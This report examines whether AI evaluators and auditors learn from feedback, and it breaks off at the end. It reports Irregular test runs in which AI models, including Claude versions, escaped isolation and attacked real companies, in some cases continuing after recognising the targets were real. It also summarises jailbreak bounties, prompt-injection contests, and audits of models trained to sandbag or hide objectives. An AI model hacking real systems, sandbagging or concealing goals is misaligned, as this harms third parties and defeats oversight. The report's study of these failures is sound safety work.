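| Anthropic (early Claude Opus 4.6) | Irregular | January | Its own search, in August | 9 September |
| Anthropic (three other models) | Irregular | From April | Its own search, by 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | Irregular | May | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Unclear | From Irregular, on 29 July | 4 August |
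| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | From Irregular, in late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) | UK AISI | From 25 July | From UK AISI, on 3 August | 4 August |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the Irregular incidents in May, but Anthropic's dates rule that out.

The later Irregular tests repeated an earlier error, but Anthropic says neither company knew about it before Anthropic's July search. So Irregular had plenty of practice between January and July but no outcome feedback.

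Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Anthropic's July search supports this, as it found only six such runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 33,000 for an 80% chance.

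But this explains only why nobody noticed the attacks. The open connection was part of the set-up whether or not a model misused it. Testing the connection before each exercise would have shown that it was open without anyone reading a transcript, and Anthropic lists this among the precautions that could have helped. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

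UK AISI got its feedback much sooner. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It had less excuse for being surprised, since it started the test four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Still, four days is little time to redesign a test, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated system, whereas UK AISI had chosen to allow internet access.

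### Who was responsible for the set-up

Irregular blames "human oversight" for the most widely shared incident. Its engineers invented a company name for a scenario, and their background check failed to show that the name matched a real web domain. Some models targeted the real company because the test system was connected to the internet. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that human error and time pressure had led to misconfigured isolation controls, and that the company had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day the fault was discovered, because it was at least six months old by then.

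Irregular also traces the problem to a "single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents. If only one scenario was at fault, Irregular could retire it, but if the fault lay in how Irregular connected its test systems, it needed to check every scenario. Irregular seems to have acted on the second possibility. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that by 7 August Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests and would not restore it without a new containment process.

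The developers were partly responsible. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. It also says that either company could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Developers probably also contribute to the time pressure that Lahav described, because they decide when to release their models.

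This is a good argument about detection, because Anthropic had the record of the January incident for months without noticing it. The argument is weaker for the original fault, because four clients had the same problem in the same company's test environment. One bad configuration is a more likely explanation than four separate misunderstandings.

Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of transcripts from tests that had internet access, which included the January incident. Anthropic found them in August only because it was gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular as the partner in that incident too. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others as severe or worse. Finding all four is only weak evidence that the scan misses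 little, because a scan that missed three incidents in ten would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

### Confidentiality and shared lessons

Once Irregular knew of the fault, it warned its clients quickly. It told OpenAI two days after hearing of the fault from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Before then, separate contracts probably made the fault harder to find, because each developer concentrated on its own model's results and only Irregular could compare problems across all four clients. If any client had found and reported the fault in the spring, Irregular could have protected the others.

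The public and other evaluators had to wait much longer for the full picture. The four developers made their first disclosures over a span of seven weeks. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Later in August, Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its incidents until 18 September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported that Google had not thought the incidents warranted public disclosure because they caused the companies no harm.

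Irregular's contracts may have required it to keep quiet. If all four developers had confidentiality terms like OpenAI's, Irregular could not have published a full count without their consent. But Irregular attributed the delay to respect for its clients' processes and did not mention a contractual ban. It might also have chosen to keep quiet to protect its clients or itself.

In its much fuller report, UK AISI named the models, counted the incidents, gave detection times and promised an independent review. Irregular gave no total or dates, and Woodward complained to The Record that an outside reader could not falsify anything in its account. UK AISI may have been able to say more because it has no paying clients to protect.

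Publication helped others learn. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records, and that search exposed the fault at Irregular. If OpenAI, one of Irregular's clients, had kept its accident private, Irregular might never have received this feedback. By the end of August, METR (2026) had also made an initial scan of its own tests and reported no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them.

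Irregular now wants developers and testers to agree in advance on how they will share evidence such as transcripts. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October, points out that testing contracts cover a single engagement. If a tester finds a fault three months later, it may be unable to tell a past client whether that client's runs used the faulty configuration. The commentary suggests recording the version, the configuration and who approved it for every test. US government guidance issued the same month, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), asks companies that train or test advanced agents to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance is voluntary, so a confidentiality clause could still override it.

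### The clients stayed

None of the four developers is known to have dropped Irregular. OpenAI said it would continue the partnership and contribute to a white paper Irregular is writing on running such tests safely. Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing process. Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. On 23 September, five days after Google's confirmation, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Irregular was seeking new funding at more than three times its 2025 valuation.

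Irregular has not visibly lost business, the most familiar penalty for error. Its clients have respectable reasons to stay. Irregular has now found and repaired this fault, while a replacement might have one that nobody has discovered yet. Few firms can do the work, and a developer that shares the blame would find it hard to justify dismissing its partner. So far, though, the market has not improved through clients replacing firms that make errors, so any improvement has to come from changes at the existing firms.

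Irregular says it will document each test's set-up with the client, recheck fictional names before every run, and have people read more of what models do. It is also creating an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. These changes address the faults that came to light and could well prevent a repeat. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have worked, because Irregular has not published the results of any check on the new set-up.

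### Running a test and judging a model

Leaving a test system online is an error in running a test, and it does not show that Irregular misjudged how dangerous any model was. The incidents can hardly have affected its measurements, because if one run in 10,000 goes astray, a model's success rate can change by at most 0.01 percentage points. Harmless use of the connection could have a larger effect, since a model that looked things up online during a supposedly isolated test would seem more capable than it was. Irregular's figure counts only incidents, so it does not show how often this happened.

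The more important error for accuracy was the failure to notice evidence in the January run that an early version of Opus 4.6 would attack a real organisation's systems in pursuit of its task. Anthropic released the finished model without knowing this. Irregular's job was to measure hacking ability, not recklessness, so Anthropic is at least as responsible for the failure. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

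Irregular's one judgment about the models' conduct came in August, when it wrote that the incident with the matching name revealed nothing particularly notable about "the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model", because most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. That is reasonable about capability but doubtful about behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, one of which involved a fictional company that shared a real company's name. There are very few cases and Google is describing its own product, but the models seem to differ in a way that a safety evaluator should want to investigate.

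Anthropic had made a similar misjudgment. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In six weeks of further work, Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It found biased reasoning and recklessness, and concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

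The developer, Anthropic, clearly improved its own judgment here, apparently because it had more time and better methods. Irregular has published no comparable re-examination. METR is responsible for the outside check on Anthropic's revised view, under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

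## Red-teamers and auditors in tests with a known answer

Irregular ran faulty tests for at least six months before anyone told it about the faults. But in bug bounties, public contests and planted-fault tests, the organisers decide beforehand what counts as success, so evaluators learn within minutes or days whether they succeeded. Any gain from practice should therefore be easiest to see in these settings. Organisers have kept counts for some years. For example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) released 38,961 attacks by paid crowdworkers on models that are now obsolete. However, nearly all the published figures are totals, which are little help in judging whether any one person improved.

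### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to screen conversations with its models and block dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It pays outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, methods that get past these safeguards on all or most of a set of forbidden questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty on an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took part. These participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. The reward for a single report increased with the number of questions it answered, up to $15,000. Participants submitted 113 reports, so at least 70 of them submitted none. No report answered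 all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

Reviewers rejected 17 reports as not applicable and nine more for attacking the wrong subject area. If all 26 count as false alarms, the false-alarm rate is 23%. The accepted reports should also count for somewhat less, because the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak had instead exposed a deployment mistake that let the system release a little more text after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this as a jailbreak, although the fault was worth finding.

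In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports about 3,700 hours of attacks by 339 people. The four entrants who cleared all eight levels received all $55,000 of the prize money. Four out of 339 is a success rate of 1.2%, but the 339 seem to include only people who cleared the first level, so the true rate was probably lower. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, so the number of successes is one, two or four depending on the definition.

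Anthropic also kept its bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) brought people from the first programme into another that spring, with rewards of up to $25,000, and moved them on to a third in May. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the bounty as ongoing. Anthropic therefore probably has records of the same people attacking its safeguards over many months, which is what a study of learning needs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report later results by system instead. They count high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

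| Safeguard | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Anthropic changed the defences each time, so the falling rate does not mean the red-teamers got worse. It is also weaker evidence of better defences than it seems. If the oldest and newest safeguards were equally easy to break, and the 14 flaws found in the two were spread at random over the queries, the newest would still have had at most one flaw about 15% of the time.

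The test of the two-stage version provides a confirmed miss, which is scarcer evidence. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in full detail, but experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid attackers missed an existing fault despite making 569,000 queries, which should lower confidence in the production version's result of one flaw found in 198,000 queries.

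### The Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan runs public prize contests sponsored by AI developers and UK AISI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one from March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest with a $40,000 prize pool. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, file or web page that an agent will read. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to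 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two contests paid about $3 and $5 per success, while Anthropic's public demo paid nearly $14,000 per winner. Successes in different contests are not comparable, so comparing contest results over time does not measure progress.

Dziemian and colleagues report that contributions followed a Pareto distribution, with a small minority of participants supplying a large share. They also looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several tasks. One participant produced the entire largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the 13 models. Each of the next three families also had a single author. A developer that hires red-teamers based on a contest's average success rate could therefore be disappointed, because very few participants perform close to that average.

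The injection contest also produced something close to a false-alarm rate. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, so each submission was roughly a claim to have succeeded. Judges rejected about 87% of the 67,634 submissions. Most of the rejected submissions were probably hopeful guesses, since there seems to have been little penalty for a wrong claim. If Gray Swan imposed a small penalty for each rejected claim, the rejection rate would become a useful measure of whether red-teamers can recognise a real fault and whether they get better at it.

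### Practice, dropouts and moving targets

In the injection contest, the success rate against each model stayed roughly constant throughout. This alone suggests that participants did not learn much in two weeks, but other changes could have hidden any improvement. Gray Swan introduced new scenarios partway through, and people who had solved the easy ones may have moved on to harder ones.

Dropouts, by contrast, push the success rate up. If skilled attackers succeed in 8% of attempts and novices in 1%, and each group makes half of the attempts, the overall rate is 4.5%. If most of the novices then give up, so that the skilled group makes nine attempts in ten, the rate rises to 7.3% without anyone having learned anything. A contest that pays only for success encourages novices to give up. A flat rate could therefore come from no learning and few dropouts, or from several large changes that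 cancel out.

Some results hint that red-teamers learned during the contests. Successes against several models rose steeply for a while, possibly because someone had found an effective method and begun to reuse it. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring contest late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it. The red-teamers still taking part by then had practised for weeks, but they were probably also better to begin with than those who had left.

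Anthropic's demo avoids one of these complications because the classifiers stayed the same all week. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Persistence clearly helped, but participants had to work through eight levels, so the winners would have finished late even if their skill hadn't changed. Anthropic also didn't announce the main prizes until the third day, which may have attracted stronger attackers or made existing participants work harder.

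The data for a better study probably exist. According to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held the injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Each round brings in new scenarios and the latest models, which keeps the contest relevant but makes it hard to compare results across rounds. Gray Swan could fix this by including one old model with an unchanged set of tasks in every round. It could then compare returning participants with their own earlier results, so that people who left would not affect the comparison. Comparing them with newcomers would show whether knowledge of the old model had simply spread online. Some attacks would still need to be repeated, because successful ones often failed when Dziemian and colleagues ran them again on the same model.

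### Auditing a model with a planted fault

A red-teamer who breaks a model has shown that it has a fault. Auditors are more often asked whether a model has a fault, and to test how well they judge this, the organisers have to build the fault themselves.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the automated scorers in its training would reward, even when those scorers were mistaken, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim had three days to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data all succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model questions.

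This is probably some evidence that auditors need deep access, and it is often cited as such, but there were only four teams. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. Every team also examined the same faulty model, so the exercise could not show how often an auditor would wrongly report a fault in a sound one.

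UK AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested auditors on five models, some honest and some trained to underperform under certain conditions. The auditors, a separate team from the models' makers, could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an auditor who treated every jump in score as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms. Only one team did the exercise, and only once, so the results cannot establish a detection rate. A method's success after the organisers have revealed the answers is also weaker evidence, because the auditors then know what to look for.

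*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of cases by automating the auditor. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or holding a secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates them with a set of tools the researchers choose. Because the researchers can keep the agent the same, they can attribute a change in its success to the tools or to the models.

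The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. It did better on models trained on artificial documents than on models trained on examples of the behaviour, and training the models not to confess made the audits harder still. An organiser could therefore make auditors seem more skilled by switching to the easier method, perhaps without realising it.

### Why success may not carry over to natural faults

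Auditors who have read the same papers as the organisers will tend to look for the faults the organisers thought to plant. A planted fault is also usually narrow and has an agreed description, so auditors can stop once they have found it. A natural fault may be a loose collection of bad behaviours that two competent auditors would describe differently, and they have no clear point at which to stop looking.

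Planted faults may not always be easier to find than ordinary ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to disclose their faults, and a model with an ordinary defect might not have had that training. How hard a planted fault is to find depends on its makers' choices, and there is no set of natural faults with known answers to check those choices against.

Planted-fault tests also make faults common. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. In a test where half the models are faulty, 80% of the auditor's flags are correct. If only one real model in twenty has such a fault, about 17% of its flags are correct (0.04 out of 0.04 + 0.19), though its skill hasn't changed. A developer who hires this auditor because of the test result will soon complain about false alarms, and the auditor may respond by reporting less.

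### How medical laboratories improved

Medical laboratories have much longer experience of tests with a known answer. In proficiency testing, an outside organiser sends laboratories samples without saying what they contain, then compares the laboratories' results with the expected ones. Unlike a back-check, this does not require repeating a real patient's test. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* explains that a 1988 US law requires proficiency testing for laboratories that run anything beyond the simplest tests. American laboratories generally pay the organiser, but this matters less than a developer paying an AI evaluator, because the organiser sets the right answer before the laboratory reports anything.

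Failures tend to become rarer over successive rounds of testing. *Implementation of GeneXpert MTB/Rif proficiency testing program* covers Ugandan laboratories that use an automated test for tuberculosis. The share with unsatisfactory scores fell from 12.5% in the first full round, in 2016, to 3.7% in the fourth, in 2018. Of the 32 failures, 17 came from laboratories taking part for the first time, nine from those on their second attempt, five from those on their third and one from a laboratory on a later attempt. The drop across attempts may partly reflect that fewer laboratories had reached a third or fourth attempt, so fewer could fail at that stage. Failures by first-timers also fell, from nine in 2016 to one in the last round. Unless very few newcomers took part in that round, they were arriving better prepared, which practice within the scheme can't explain.

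A Thai programme for a tuberculosis urine test checked directly for selection. *Toward a National Tuberculosis Lateral-Flow Urine Lipoarabinomannan (LF-LAM) External Quality Assessment Program* reports that the pass rate rose from 25 of 30 laboratories in 2025 to 39 of 40 in the final round of 2026. Newcomers and repeat participants started with similar pass rates, and the repeat participants made fewer errors over successive rounds. The rise in the pass rate is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.046 suggests, because the usual two-sided version of the same test gives about 0.08. With so few failures, the comparison of newcomers and repeat participants could also easily miss a real difference.

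Following the same laboratories over time gives better evidence of learning. *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program* found that the overall Z-score, which measures how far a result lies from the expected value, fell by 41% between the first and last rounds. Nearly all the laboratories improved, so weak laboratories dropping out cannot fully explain the fall. *The Italian External Quality Assessment Program for Cystic Fibrosis Sweat Chloride Test* also found significant improvement among 11 laboratories that kept taking part, though laboratories that stay may be unusually keen to improve.

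Both programmes gave laboratories guidance as well as scores. The antimalarial organisers provided technical advice and found that most systematic errors had causes that were easy to correct. The Italian organisers urged laboratories that performed poorly to review their procedures and contact specialists, and held two meetings a year to discuss results. These programmes therefore don't show that AI evaluators would improve through repeated testing alone, or from being told only whether they passed or failed.

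A long-running scheme also doesn't bring everyone up to the same level. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* reviewed 150 laboratories that tested for inherited metabolic disorders between 2004 and 2014. Results were better on more recent samples, but a minority of laboratories still made most of the errors. Depending on the test, laboratories detected 88% to 93% of the abnormalities in the measurements but correctly interpreted only 82% to 91% of the cases. AI evaluation may well have a similar gap between finding a fault and judging what it means, and most of the contests score only whether participants find the fault.

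### Laboratories that know they are being tested

Most proficiency tests are open, meaning the laboratory knows which samples are the test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a study of veterinary laboratories, notes that a laboratory that normally measures each sample once may measure the test sample several times and report the average. Averaging four measurements halves the random error, so the laboratory can pass with a precision its customers never get. Some laboratories reportedly stop other work and recalibrate their instruments before the test, though the study calls this evidence anecdotal. *Blind testing in firearms* raises the same concern about forensic examiners and adds that researchers have found many of the examiners' proficiency tests too easy.

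Human evaluators, like AI models, could behave better when they recognise a test. They might assign their best staff, buy more computing time or read every transcript, then go back to rushing afterwards. Their scores could improve from round to round because they got better at preparing for the test.

The remedy is to disguise the test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this in six of its sections, from toxicology to digital evidence. Staff studied how real evidence reaches each section, then made up cases that looked the same and submitted them among the real ones. These cases test the paperwork, handling and reporting as well as the analysis. For an AI evaluator, this would include the network set-up, where Irregular went wrong.

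### A comparable scheme for AI evaluators

An organiser independent of both developers and evaluators would have to build the models and keep the answers secret. It would need to plant faults in some models, using several methods, and leave others sound so that it could count false alarms as well as misses. Each evaluator would get the same access and time, and would give a probability for every suspected fault. The organiser could score these probabilities much as forecasting tournaments do. It would have to track each evaluator's results from round to round, and show separate results for newcomers and for evaluators who had left.

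The organiser would also need to know whether one round was harder than the last. It could reuse a few models whose answers had never been released. It could also run an unchanged automated auditor, like the AuditBench agent, on every new set. If the agent's success rate fell while the human evaluators' stayed the same, the humans had probably improved.

Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 audits of faulty models per period. Fifteen evaluators who each audited 14 such models would supply 210. At three days and three people per audit, that is about 1,900 person-days, or roughly eight working years, and including an equal number of sound models would double the work. The whole field employs only a few hundred people full-time. The estimate of 200 audits would be too low if all the evaluators received the same 14 models, because one very hard model would defeat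 most of them at once. With a correlation of 0.1 between evaluators on the same model, the requirement rises to about 480 audits, unless the organiser uses the same models in both periods. Fourteen faulty models per evaluator would be enough to expose a very poor evaluator, but far too few to rank the good ones.

Disguising the tests would be harder than in Houston. An evaluator normally knows whose model it is testing, so a developer would have to present a version with a planted fault as an ordinary candidate for release. The organiser should choose the fault, because a developer could plant an easy one to make a favoured evaluator look good. Evaluators would have to agree in their contracts that a few jobs each year might be such tests. They would spend some of their scarce pre-release time on a model that nobody intended to release, but would find out soon afterwards what they had missed.

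## Algorithm audits required by law in the European Union and New York City

The European Union's Digital Services Act and New York City's Local Law 144 both require companies to pay outsiders to audit their algorithms every year. In both places, public officials later examine some of the same companies. Their findings can also be used to check the auditors' accuracy, though they come late and can be disputed. Because the audits are repeated each year, the results might show whether paid auditors improve.

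### How a platform buys its audit

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These services must assess the risks they create, such as sales of dangerous goods or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. Under Article 37 they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have obeyed the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also investigate them and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered by these rules in August 2026, so OpenAI will have to pay for these audits too.

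For each obligation, the auditor concludes that the service complied ("positive"), complied but could improve ("positive with comments") or did not comply ("negative"). One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs "reasonable" assurance, which the EU's audit rules, as reproduced by Lexaris, describe as high but not absolute confidence. An auditor who lacks evidence can decline to give an opinion.

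Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. An auditor may not serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the matters under audit from a year before the audit until a year after. But the company chooses its auditor and can buy unrelated services from it. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the first auditors had existing relationships with the platforms. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller firm, audited Wikipedia.

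Companies audited under the European Union's Digital Services Act help set the benchmarks used to judge them. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO lists interpreting the Act's requirements and developing benchmarks among X's responsibilities. Auditors can comment on a benchmark, but KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that many of the companies' benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to audit.

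### More positive opinions in the second round

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the opinions in the first two rounds of reports, from late 2024 and late 2025. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it worked from public reports.

| Opinions on individual obligations | First round (19 services) | Second round (23 services) |
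|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as a steady improvement in audit outcomes, which is a claim about the companies. The table does not show how well the auditors judged them, because it would look the same if the auditors had become more lenient.

New services explain at most part of the rise. Four joined in the second round, including the porn site Stripchat, which received the only fully positive report. If every service had the same number of obligations and the original 19 had stayed at 72%, adding four services at 100% would have raised the average only to about 77%.

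Missing opinions could matter more. KPMG's percentages add up to 100, so they leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. If auditors marked 11 of 100 obligations negative one year and declined to judge five of those 11 the next, the negative share would fall from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95), even if no company had changed anything. In the second round, auditors of 17% of services reached no conclusion on the duty to reduce systemic risks.

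Some of the improvement is probably real. Depending on the clause, 13% to 25% of first-round opinions on recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see) were negative. In the second round none were, and no auditor abstained on the duty to explain how these systems work. Companies may well have fixed what the auditors had criticised, which can happen without the auditors becoming more accurate.

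Other changes are harder to interpret. The share of services with a negative opinion on how they tell people what they decided about reported content rose from 15% to 43%, while the share with a negative opinion on how they process those reports fell from 36% to 14%. The two figures add up to about the same total in both years, so auditors may have filed similar faults under a different paragraph, though companies could also have become better at processing reports and worse at telling people about their decisions.

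The share of overall opinions that were negative barely changed, from 84% in the first round to 83% in the second. A large change was unlikely, because if a service has 75 obligations and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, the chance of a clean report is only about 1%. Auditors also applied the label inconsistently. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion without marking any single obligation negative, because it could not judge ten of them. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

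The reports have become somewhat more specific. Most second-round reports include a table of opinions by obligation, which KPMG found was not usual in the first round. X's first audit was one of two that did not follow the international standard used by the other 17, but BDO followed it when auditing X in the second round. Auditors still disclosed their testing methods unevenly, and their approach to protecting children was inconsistent in both rounds.

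In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, which gave auditors a common standard. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies in the third round compared their practices with the guidelines. FTI rejected Pornhub's arguments against site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. If auditors judge this duty more consistently from now on, the guidelines are more likely to be the cause than experience. The share of positive opinions in the third round will also be hard to compare with earlier rounds, because the audits may cover more topics. Compact, in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expects them to cover a code on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data.

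A positive opinion may also reflect better paperwork more than lower risk. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review of how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, concluded that the second set of risk reports consolidated existing practice and was not a step in a learning process. Albert similarly criticizes the first audits for mostly checking whether a company had documented its procedures.

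### No opinion where the Commission was investigating

The best test of these auditors would be to compare their opinions with the Commission's later findings on the same duties. In the clearest cases, there is no opinion to compare:

| Service and duties | Auditor's opinion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| X: interface design, advertising repository, researchers' access to data | BDO, for August 2024 to June 2025: none | December 2025: breach, fine of €120 million |
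| AliExpress: assessing and reducing risks | KPMG, first round: none | July 2026: breach, fine of €550 million |
| Facebook and Instagram: assessing and reducing risks | EY, first round: none | December 2026: preliminary finding of a breach over scam advertising |

The decision against X was the Commission's first finding of non-compliance under the Digital Services Act. In the decision, the Commission responds to a claim about the independent audit's conclusions, so audits are part of the legal argument (European Commission, 2026). The Commission also fined AliExpress in a case about sales of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Insider reports a preliminary finding against Meta over deepfakes and fraudulent advertising, which Meta rejects (*Еврокомиссия обвинила Meta в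 нарушении законодательства ЕС из-за дипфейков и мошеннической рекламы*).

The gaps follow an industry policy. The European Contact Group, a coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. It says the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks the auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

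The stated reason is weak as a general rule, because auditors never see everything and reasonable assurance does not require them to. The policy also removes the hardest cases from the auditors' record; Apollo Research did the same when it declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors cannot be proved wrong on these duties, but they also don't learn how good their judgment would have been.

BDO did not fully assess 24 of the 75 requirements covered in its report on X. It gave no opinion on ten. For the other 14, it checked only the design of X's processes, because X had reported no occasion to use them during the audit period. Those 14 included the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. BDO marked the remaining 51 requirements positive or positive with comments.

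### The auditor X replaced

FTI, which does not follow the coalition's policy, had given opinions on X in the first round despite the Commission's investigation. FTI was the only auditor in that round to issue negative opinions on managing systemic risk. Among other things, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems and advertising affected those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. X then hired BDO, a member of the coalition.

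X's switch to BDO may have been a penalty for its previous auditor's critical opinion. Only two of the 19 services changed auditors between the first two rounds, and the other, AliExpress, had not received a negative opinion on managing risk. But nobody has shown that X chose BDO because it expected the firm to stay silent, and auditors do not always lose the clients they criticize. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative opinion on protecting children. Negative opinions are also common enough that auditors evidently feel able to give them, at least on routine duties.

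The Commission had still not ruled on X's systemic-risk duties in December 2025, so FTI's judgment on them remained untested. Agreement between FTI and the Commission on the duties it did rule on would have been weak evidence of FTI's skill, because FTI could have read the Commission's preliminary findings against X before finishing its audit. The audit ran from 17 March to 26 August 2024 (FTI Consulting, 2024), and the Commission published those findings in July. *EU Commission Identifies Preliminary Breaches of Digital Services Act by X* (Werner, 2024) lists deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data among them.

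Auditors also receive feedback late. The decision against X came more than 15 months after FTI finished its audit, and X had replaced FTI by then. AliExpress had also changed auditors well before the Commission fined it. The former auditors can still read the decisions, but they can no longer apply what they learn to the same client.

### When auditor and regulator can both be right

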